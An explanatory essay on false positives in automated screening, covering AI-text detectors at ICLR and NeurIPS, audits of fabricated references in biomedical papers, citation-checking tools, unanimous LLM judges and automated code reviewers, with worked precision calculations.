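Reviewers can check a flagged reference by searching for the work. A flag from an AI-writing detector is harder to check, because nothing outside the text proves who wrote it. Two conferences handled this problem differently.

ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews people should check. Because detectors can be wrong, it said it would act on a flagged paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference. It also ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs about a review only if both flagged it as entirely machine-written. The area chairs treated that as one sign of low quality among others.

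The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments instead of experiments, rejected papers largely on the basis of an AI-text detector's score. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, which divides a text into short passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags.

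NeurIPS (2026) describes several steps the chairs took to avoid wrong flags. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%. The chairs switched to passages of about 100 words, so that a little AI text would not make a long stretch of human writing count as AI, and the share fell to 12.7%. They accepted that this would miss more AI-written papers. Of ten position papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test, only seven still scored at least 90%.

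The chairs also ran Pangram, with its usual passages, on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50% or more. By the rule for zero counts, the true rate of such scores on human-written papers could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 papers among 969. Other audits the chairs cite put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one paper.

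The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them over this score, or another rejected paper | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
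| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors prove compliance | 123 |

The chairs presumably meant the 50% threshold to catch authors who lied about using AI, but it can also penalize authors who truthfully said they used none. If Pangram wrongly gave such an author's paper a score of 60%, the chairs would reject it without an ordinary appeal. A paper with the same score would stay in review if its author had admitted using AI.

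For the 123 papers that scored between 80% and 90%, authors had to provide a version history from before and after they used AI, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence. They openly placed the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community should not have to do the work of distinguishing more finely between careful and careless users of AI. That argument is reasonable for authors who used AI heavily and could have kept records, but not for someone who wrote the paper alone in an offline editor and had no reason to expect an accusation.

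### What large audits can establish

Audits of published papers are much larger and usually aim to measure a trend, not to punish anyone. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, screened 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. The researchers checked only these, comparing each reference with its record.

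Software first removed mismatches caused by errors in reading the references, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then screened out harmless ones such as shortened titles. The researchers searched for the remaining references in PubMed, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They called a reference fabricated only if all four searches failed, and recorded a wrong identifier if any search found the work.

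This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three people then checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and precision was 91%. Topaz said in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that wrong flags were the hardest technical problem in the project, because even a tiny error rate produces a great many of them among 97 million references.

At 91% precision, about 360 of the 4,046 flags are wrong, or roughly one wrong flag for every 270,000 references checked. This rate is far below that of any judge described earlier. So an automated system that includes a language model can be right about most of its flags even when it finds only one fake in 24,000 references. In this system, the language model could only clear references that another program had already flagged.

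The system probably missed many fakes, but the validation couldn't measure how many. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another work's number. Any fake without a number was among the 23% of references the researchers excluded, along with most books and websites.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues suggests how large the gap may be. They estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated in August 2025, or 8,140 that month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers. In the last quarter of 2025, the Topaz team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is 0.013% of references at about 39 checked per paper. The two estimates for the same archive differ by a factor of about 20.

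The methods explain at least some of this. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise in unmatched references since language models came into wide use, so gaps in databases and misread titles cancel out as long as they stay equally common. If authors began to cite more works that databases don't list, the estimate would be too high. But the estimate counts only invented titles and leaves out references that list invented authors for real papers, and Zhao and colleagues consider it a lower bound.

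The growth that both audits report is more certain than either total. Topaz and colleagues found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023. Even if all of those were wrong flags, the same error rate would explain only about 4 of the 51.3 per 10,000 found at the end of 2025.

We can't infer much about a particular author from either result. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of references in PubMed Central went unmatched before ChatGPT. With hallucinations adding another 0.27%, an unmatched reference would have a 35% chance of being hallucinated (0.27 divided by 0.77). Zhao and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to compare groups of authors, and the errors average out over thousands of papers. But any one author's unmatched reference would more likely be genuine than hallucinated.

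The flags from Topaz and colleagues are much stronger evidence, but publishing a list of the flagged papers would still lead to some authors being wrongly accused. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 of the papers had only one or two fabricated references. A paper with a single flag has a 9% chance of containing no fabricated references, if that flag is as likely to be wrong as the average one. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references checked had no matching publication, so a few wrong flags would hardly change the conclusion about that paper.

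Group patterns can't fill the gap either. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams. A venue that treated inexperience or solo authorship as evidence would catch more fakes, but it would also suspect honest beginners more than honest professors with the same references. The NeurIPS position track did something similar when it lowered its threshold for authors with several solo papers.

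Two audits of NeurIPS 2025 also disagree. GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 accepted papers, or 1.1%, after a staff member checked every flag. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly 5% of papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, without counting errors in venue or year. GPTZero may have missed many fakes, or many of the references that Russinovich and colleagues flagged may be real works. Finding out would require comparing the two lists reference by reference.

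### Eight real references in a sample of 75

Precision measured in one audit doesn't carry over to another use of the same tool, as an audit of chatbot citations shows. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and searched for them in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Naser scored each citation out of 100 by how well its title, authors and year matched the best record, and classed those below 65 as hallucinated. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then searched the web for 75 of these and found 8 (10.7%).

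Nearly nine in ten of those flags seem to have been right, though the sample is small and the second checker can also make mistakes. But the tool was checking chatbot output that contained many fakes. In the main results, which also count partial matches as hallucinated, 29,028 citations failed the check. If at least 10.7% of those were real, the tool flagged more than 3,100 real citations and confirmed 40,529, a false-positive rate of about 7%. If only 2% of citations were fake, a tool with that false-positive rate would be right in only about 22% of its flags, even if it caught every fake.

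The published hallucination rates are too high because they count these recovered citations, which are real, as hallucinated. Naser wrongly treats the same citations as a reason to call the rates conservative. Partial matches also inflate the rates, since 71 of the 75 in a separate sample were genuine.

### People accused on a tool's word

The clearest cases of wrong accusations come from universities and concern AI-written text. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for many of them, and the instructor told the class that those essays would get no credit. Some of the students were about to graduate, and the university held back diplomas while it investigated. According to news reports at the time, the university cleared several students, at least one of whom had shown a document's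 edit history, and one other student admitted to using ChatGPT. The university said nobody failed the class or missed graduation over the matter.

ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users and was not built to detect AI writing, so its answer was not evidence. It also wrongly answered yes in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case from the same year, when a lawyer asked whether a decision it had invented was real. That error was a miss, because ChatGPT confirmed a fabrication rather than a wrong suspicion. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000 for filing invented decisions.

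In October 2025, Australia's ABC News reported on a larger case at Australian Catholic University. The university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and staff had relied on Turnitin's AI detector. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. During that time her transcript listed her results as withheld, which she believed was the reason she missed out on a graduate job. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

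That quarter is not a false-positive rate. The university may have dismissed some cases against students who did use AI because it couldn't prove them, and upheld others against students who couldn't prove their innocence. The denominator is also wrong, because it should be the number of honest essays that staff ran through the detector.

Documented cases involving references are rarer, and in the best-known ones the flags were correct. After GPTZero flagged citations in a NeurIPS paper by Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, Cho checked them, agreed that they were wrong and told the conference. Topaz began the PubMed Central audit after a similar experience. A chatbot that Topaz used to polish a commentary added a fake reference. Topaz checked every citation but missed the fake one until a journal editor questioned it. A correct flag helps the author if it comes as a question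 before publication.

ICLR's example of a paper with a translated title shows how a reference can be wrongly flagged, but ICLR doesn't say that any author had a paper rejected because of a wrong flag. The reviewers did their work before authors received a decision, so many wrongly flagged authors may never have known about the flag.

### Do people overturn wrong flags?

Every venue that asks people to confirm flags assumes that they will notice the wrong ones, and the results so far suggest that they often do. GPTZero's staff cleared 40 of 90 papers, and when Sakai and colleagues had people check the 2,950 papers with suspect references, nine tenths had no hallucinated reference. These people were looking for errors in a tool's output and knew that many flags would be wrong. A tired area chair who has seen twenty correct flags in a row might check the next one less carefully.

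The three experts who validated the PubMed Central audit judged the same evidence independently and sometimes disagreed about whether a reference was fabricated. Their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because experts can disagree in this way, one reviewer's confirmation doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated.

Having three reviewers helps less if the later ones know what the earlier ones decided. If each reviewer mistakenly upholds one wrong flag in ten, three working independently would all uphold only one in a thousand. But ICLR's program chairs reviewed flags after the area chairs, and if they knew the earlier verdict and tended to trust it, the combined rate could stay close to one in ten. All three reviewers can also make the same mistake when a title has been translated, because each may search for the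 English words and find nothing.

People who don't check for themselves can be misled by a model's assessments, as a randomised experiment published by DeVerna and colleagues in 2024 shows. About 2,000 Americans judged political headlines, and some of them saw an assessment of each one from a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its assessment was unsure.

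The participants were ordinary readers with no duty to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often a program chair would uphold a wrong flag. They were more like a colleague or employer who hears that a tool has flagged someone's work and may think less of the author without looking up the reference.

People also miss fabricated references when no tool prompts them to check. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review. They also estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, though arXiv did not design its moderation to check reference lists. Abandoning screening would therefore let through many fakes that it catches and reviewers miss.

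### How common is the harm?

Case reports can't show how often screening wrongly flags honest authors. A reporter is most likely to hear from an accused person who has good evidence, such as a full edit history, and is willing to speak publicly. A student who writes without saving drafts may accept a penalty and never appear in any count. Nobody reports the thousands of flags that a reviewer clears in two minutes, either. A few well-documented cases prove that the harm occurs, but they are consistent with a rate of one honest author in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

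Venues could publish the numbers of appeals and reversals without naming anyone, which would help show how many authors are wrongly rejected. Reversals would still undercount them, because some wrongly rejected authors don't appeal, especially if submitting again is quicker.

Venues could learn more by running their whole procedure, including the human review, on papers from before ChatGPT. Those papers contain almost no machine-written references, so nearly every flag that reviewers upheld would be either a screening mistake or a human citation error, and a closer look could tell which. If reviewers wrongly upheld no flags on 3,000 such papers, the procedure would probably wrongly flag fewer than one honest paper in 1,000, or fewer than 20 papers at a conference the size of ICLR. The reviewers would have to believe they were judging current submissions, and the test might underestimate mistakes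 on papers that cite very recent work, because databases take time to list it.

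## Tools built to avoid wrong flags, and what they miss

Reviewers have less to correct if a tool raises fewer wrong flags. Developers have tried to reduce wrong flags with methods ranging from stricter matching rules to panels of judges. Each method catches fewer real problems or leaves more work for people.

### Flagging conflicts and leaving doubts open

Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater to flag a reference only if a record contradicts it or if none of the databases has the work. The program starts with checks that need little or no searching. It looks for years in the future or before 1800, and checks that the DOI exists at doi.org, the central service for DOIs. If doi.org recognises the DOI but the publisher's website blocks the request, the program doesn't treat the DOI as dead.

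Next it searches CrossRef, DBLP and Semantic Scholar for the title and first author. It scores each record it finds, weighting the title 70% and the authors 30%. It then compares the best match with the reference, field by field, and assigns a status such as "verified", "swapped authors", "not found" or "unconfirmed".

The published counts and rates for the main set imply the following verdicts:

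| | Genuine (513) | Faulty (606) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 497 |
| Undecided | 49 | 105 |
| Verified | 438 | 4 |

The detection rate of 82.0% and the false-positive rate of 5.1% both count undecided references as passes. The program wrongly marked only 4 faulty references as verified, so nearly all of its misses are references it left undecided. Those faulty references will get through unless a person checks them.

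Suppose a conference has 10,000 references, 2% of them fabricated. At these rates, the program would flag about 660 references, including 164 fakes, and leave about 970 undecided, including 35 fakes. Checking the flagged references at five minutes each would take 55 hours. Checking the undecided ones would take another 81 hours but leave only about one fake undetected.

Most of the flags also come with evidence an editor can check, such as a DOI the registry rejects or a record with different authors. Only 52 of the 523 flags were for works the program couldn't find. The rule offers less protection for a thesis or an old report that no database lists, because the program can still flag a work that is missing from every source.

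The program mostly misses minor faults. In the main set, it caught every wholly invented reference, nearly all references that listed another paper's authors, and 88.5% of those with a slightly altered title. But it caught only 44.7% of real papers listed at the wrong conference and 21.9% of those with names missing from the author list. Missing these errors matters little to a venue that cares only about invented works, but a copy editor would want to find them.

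Even so, most flags would be wrong at realistic rates of fabrication. Kim and colleagues expect about one flag in four to be right if 2% of references are fabricated, and one in thirteen if 0.5% are. The rate they measured in real submissions was indistinguishable from zero.

### Giving a model only the doubtful references

A language model could take over some of the undecided references. In the cascade mentioned earlier, bibtex-updater sends its doubtful references to a model, which can make up to five lookups for each.

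On the main set, the program flagged 384 references, passed 498 and forwarded 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, passed 2 and left 84 unresolved. The headline result counts the unresolved references as flags. Together, the program and Sonnet caught 99.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine references. In the earlier set-up, where Sonnet judged every reference and could call the same program as a tool, it wrongly flagged 43.1% of the genuine references. The cascade doesn't send Sonnet the references that the program has already verified, so Sonnet can't flag them.

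If 2% of references are fabricated, the cascade's precision is

$$\frac{0.990\times 0.02}{0.990\times 0.02+0.037\times 0.98}=\frac{0.0198}{0.0561}\approx 0.35$$

About one flag in three would be right, compared with one in ten for Sonnet alone. If errors were independent, a paper with 40 genuine references would still have a 78% chance of at least one wrong flag.

These figures, like bibtex-updater's, are an upper bound because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark. It might miss fakes more often when they are of a kind its designers didn't think of. The cascade is also no longer ahead of bibtex-updater if flags on real works with wrong details count as false accusations.

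The model contributed little to the result on the main set. It cleared only 2 of the 237 forwarded references, so flagging all 237 would have scored almost the same. Flagging nearly all of them worked because at least nine tenths were fakes. The cascade wrongly flagged 19 genuine references in total, so at most 21 genuine ones (those 19 plus the 2 cleared) can have reached the model. At a conference with few fakes, most of the forwarded references would be genuine, and the model would have to clear them.

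The biomedical papers from 2021–2023 test that ability better, because the program left most of the genuine ones undecided. Sonnet wrongly flagged about a tenth of these and cleared most of the rest. Adding Sonnet raised detection from 77.7% to 97.5%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 11.2% to 18.9%. If 2% of references were fake, precision would fall from 12% to 9.5%.

Shi and colleagues also built CiteAudit's tool to work in stages, but it relies more on models. One model extracts the references from the PDF. The tool then searches for each reference among those it has already verified, and immediately accepts a close enough match. If it finds none, it searches the web and reads the top results, and a second model checks whether the reference's title, authors, venue and identifier agree with them. If they don't, the tool fetches records from Google Scholar and publishers' sites,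 and the second model checks again. The tool flags a reference only if it fails this last check.

A reference can therefore leave the process early only by passing, which protects genuine works that are hard to find. But a fake could also pass early. The store accepts any reference whose similarity in meaning to a stored one is above 0.92, where the maximum is 1, so a fake that differs from a stored reference by one word in the title might get through. The tool caught 95.1% of the fakes in the real-world set, so this can't have happened often there, but it could happen more after years of use, when the store would hold far more references.

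The table shows how these tools would handle 200 fake and 9,800 genuine references. All the results come from the tools' own developers, except those for Sonnet alone.

| Tool and test set | Fakes missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 alone, main set | 17 | 1,578 | 10% |
| bibtex-updater, main set | 36 | 500 | 25% |
| Cascade, main set | 2 | 363 | 35% |
| Cascade, held-out set | 2 | 568 | 26% |
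| Cascade, biomedical papers | 5 | 1,852 | 10% |
| CiteAudit's tool, real-world set | 10 | 505 | 27% |

### Verdicts between real and fake

A tool with only two verdicts has to pass or flag a reference even when its search was inconclusive. GPTZero's checker has five verdicts: "exist", "exist with minor issues", "fake", "unknown" and "unsure". It compares up to six parts of a reference with the best sources it finds, then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. If the reference or the source lacks a part, the checker records that part as unknown, not as a conflict. "Unsure" covers any case that fits none of the other verdicts.

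On 98 difficult citations, the checker caught 49 of the 52 fakes and wrongly called 2 others fake. On the 419 genuine citations described earlier, it called 2 fake. Both false-flag rates are much lower than the 47.0% that Shi and colleagues measured for GPTZero on real-world references. Their treatment of in-between verdicts can't fully explain the gap, because even if everything short of a full match counted as a flag, GPTZero's rate on its own set would be only 7.2%. The references or the version of the tool must have differed as well.

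A developer can also use a model's stated confidence to mark some verdicts "uncertain". Kim and colleagues removed the 10% of each model's verdicts with the lowest confidence. The false-positive rate on the remaining references fell from 16.1% to 11.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 15.4% to 9.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate stayed at about 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose confidence doesn't predict its accuracy.

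Setting aside references that a tool can't settle doesn't necessarily save labour. Among 10,000 references, setting aside a tenth would leave people about 1,000 to check and prevent roughly 500 wrong flags. This mainly benefits authors, who aren't accused of anything when a reference is left unsettled.

If nobody checks the references a tool marks "uncertain", they all pass, and a tool that gives this verdict often will let many fakes through. Before screening starts, a venue should estimate how many uncertain verdicts to expect and decide who will handle them.

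### Flagging only when every judge agrees

Another way to make a tool more cautious is to ask for several verdicts and flag an item only if all of them are flags. The earlier example of two independent judges extends to any number. If $k$ verdicts are independent, the chance that all of them are flags is $d^k$ for a faulty item and $f^k$ for a genuine one, so a unanimous flag multiplies the odds of a fault by

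$$\left(\frac{d}{f}\right)^k$$

Requiring a unanimous verdict to flag an item lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but it lowers the smaller rate proportionally more. Sonnet 4.6 has a detection rate of 91.6% and a false-positive rate of 16.1%. Requiring three independent verdicts to agree would cut these to 77% and 0.4%. At 2% prevalence, precision would rise from 10% to 79%.

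Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. If two judges each wrongly flag a share $f$ of genuine items and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both flag is

$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

If two judges each wrongly flag 16.1% of genuine items ($f = 0.161$), both wrongly flag the same item 2.6% of the time when their errors are independent, 9.3% when the correlation is 0.5, and 16.1% when they always make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, gave about as much information as two independent votes.

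Running the same model several times can only remove errors that vary from run to run. If the model flags a recent paper because it treats the publication year as a future date, it will probably flag it every time.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes unanimity in everyday use. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, uses LLM judges to look for faults in its products' answers. Each judge covers one kind of fault, such as flattery, factual error or a mishandled disclosure of self-harm. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. The judges don't block anything themselves.

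The analysts had far too many flags. In 2.5 million evaluations over six months, the judges reported 140,000 faults, and a second LLM judge failed to confirm 94% of them. That doesn't prove the flags were wrong, but in a later audit of 2,482 test cases, people and fixed rules judged only 24 of 4,002 flags to be right, a precision of 0.6%.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 of the judges:

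- Most judges now run three to five times on each answer, and a flag reaches the analysts' main queue only if every run gives one. The process stops at the first pass, so most answers still need only about one run.
- Each judge uses whichever of three models worked best for its task.
- Most judges have softer instructions, for example to flag only clear violations or only faults that dominate the answer. The flattery judge used to react to three phrases of excessive praise. It now needs at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

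After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct, so precision rose to 48.9%. Wrong flags fell by 99%. The number of correct flags also rose, but this may be partly because people checked the later flags more thoroughly. The team also used these cases to choose the settings, so the judges may do less well on new ones.

The team's records point to the softer instructions as the main cause of the improvement, but no experiment separated the effects of the three changes. Repeated runs were probably not the main cause. When the team changed only the number of runs, from one to three, flags from three judges fell by about 40% on average. If Sonnet's wrong flags on references also fell by 40%, with no loss of detection, its precision at 2% prevalence would rise only from 10% to 16%, far short of 79%.

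Softer instructions inevitably let through some answers that the judges used to flag, such as one with four empty compliments. To check for more serious misses, the team created 570 severe cases, with 12 to 79 for each judge. The revised judges caught all of them, while the old versions had caught between 73.3% and 100%, depending on the judge. The check also led the team to reject one version of the student-safety judge because it passed an answer that ignored a student's distress.

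That result shows that the judges still catch blatant faults, but not how many milder ones they miss. The team invented the cases, dropped any that people found borderline, and kept only those that several LLM judges also considered faulty. It then chose settings partly by how well they caught these same cases. There were also few cases, so a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter of such faults. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these limits because the judges are only one of several safeguards. They say unanimity would be the wrong choice for a system that moderates conversations as they happen.

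### Making the judge prove its complaint

Agreement between judges still leaves only opinions. For code, a tool can demand evidence by running the correction that the judge proposes. Jin and Chen tested this with a filter that acts when a model rejects a program and supplies a fix. It runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

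- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

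Suppose the model rejects the earlier program, which returns every number above a limit, because it returns 8 twice. The model's fix removes the duplicate and fails a test that expects both 8s, so the filter accepts the original program.

The table shows the results before and after filtering, with the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, HumanEval | Buggy programs accepted, HumanEval | Correct programs rejected, MBPP | Buggy programs accepted, MBPP |
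|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 88.7% → 40.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 61.2% → 27.2% | 5.3% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 30.1% → 10.2% | 11.1% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 90.8% → 23.6% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 74.1% → 43.5% | 4.3% → 4.7% |

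For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the filter removed 78 wrong flags and let through 3 more buggy programs, a far better trade-off than any rewording of the prompt achieved. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it can't be the reason Gemini appears to accept slightly fewer buggy programs after filtering. Differences of about a point are therefore probably noise.

A bug goes undetected when no test exposes it. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, four of the five models accepted one more buggy program out of 40. Jin and Chen suggest stronger tests.

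A bigger problem is that the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs should pass by design. A programmer with such tests could run them and skip the judge. In ordinary review, tests are often incomplete or missing, so the filter would have to rely more on model-written tests, which may repeat the judge's mistakes. These tests are also a likely source of the remaining wrong flags, since a correct program that passes the benchmark's tests can still fail an extra test based on an invented requirement.

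Requiring the same kind of proof works for some references. A tool that flags a reference for wrong authors can show the record with the right ones, and anyone can compare the two. But an invented paper has no record to show, so the best evidence is a list of the places searched, perhaps with the different article that its DOI leads to.

### Code reviewers that comment less

Where tests can't settle the matter, developers can still design a reviewer that comments only when the comment is likely to be useful. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI wanted an automated reviewer because coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI trained a model to review code with access to the whole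 project and the ability to run it. The company favoured precision over detection so that developers would keep trusting the comments.

A version of the earlier cost rule, adapted to comments, shows what that choice involves. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is right, $S$ the time that a correct comment saves, $V$ the time it takes to check any comment, and $A$ the further harm from a false alarm, such as lost trust. Posting the comment is worthwhile when $pS > V + (1-p)A$, or

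$$p > \frac{V+A}{S+A}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15. A comment on a bug that would waste an hour is then worth posting if it has more than a 27% chance of being right, while the threshold for a flaw that would waste ten minutes is 80%. A reviewer that follows this rule will say little about small flaws but still raise serious ones on moderate evidence.

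The reviewer handles more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and ZenML reports that developers inside the company changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) adds that it reviews every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

Neither figure measures precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Nor does either figure count the bugs the reviewer missed. Developers may take a lack of comments as approval and read the code less carefully, and Trębacz names such over-reliance as a risk. If that happens, a reviewer that comments rarely could let through bugs that people would have found without it.

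OpenAI faced the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. When the researchers made its critiques more thorough, it found more real bugs but also invented more problems. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than it did alone.

Google had set limits on false alarms long before that, for static-analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, one criterion for adding a check to Tricorder, Google's static-analysis system, is that the check must produce less than 10% "effective false positives". These are warnings that developers take no useful action on, even if the warnings are correct. Reid's *Tricorder*, a summary of Google's paper on the system, describes a "not useful" button that lets Google monitor the rate continuously.

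Google's limit applies to the share of warnings that are false positives, not the share of sound code that gets flagged, so it requires at least 90% precision, as judged by developers. By the same measure, up to 47.3% of the internal comments from OpenAI's reviewer would be false positives. The comparison is a little unfair, because a static check usually looks for one narrow pattern, while the reviewer can comment on anything. But it suggests that a tool developers trust may still fall far short of Google's standard.

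A strict limit also excludes checks that would find real faults along with many false ones. The argument for accepting this loss is that developers who learn to ignore a tool will miss its correct warnings too, so a noisy check may find more faults but lead to fewer repairs.

### When missing a fault is worse

The argument for tools that raise few warnings depends on people being able to tolerate the problems those tools miss. Under the cost rule above, a possible security hole that would take 100 hours to fix is worth a comment even if there is only a 0.4% chance that it is real. Someone reviewing code for payments or medical devices should therefore want many more warnings than the author of a small internal tool, and should set aside time to check them.

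Live moderation of children's conversations is another case. If a student mentions suicide, a teacher can check a wrong flag in a few minutes, but a miss could lead to the student's death. Requiring three judges to agree before alerting the teacher would be reckless, because a single lenient verdict would stop the alert. It makes more sense to alert the teacher when any judge flags the message. If $k$ judges reach their verdicts independently, that rule raises the detection rate from $d$ to $1-(1-d)^k$ and the false-positive rate from $f$ to $1-(1-f)^k$. Three judges that each catch 80% of such messages would together catch 99.2%. If each wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary messages, together they would wrongly flag 5.9%. Correlated errors would shrink the gain in detection here too, because the judges would tend to miss the same veiled remarks.
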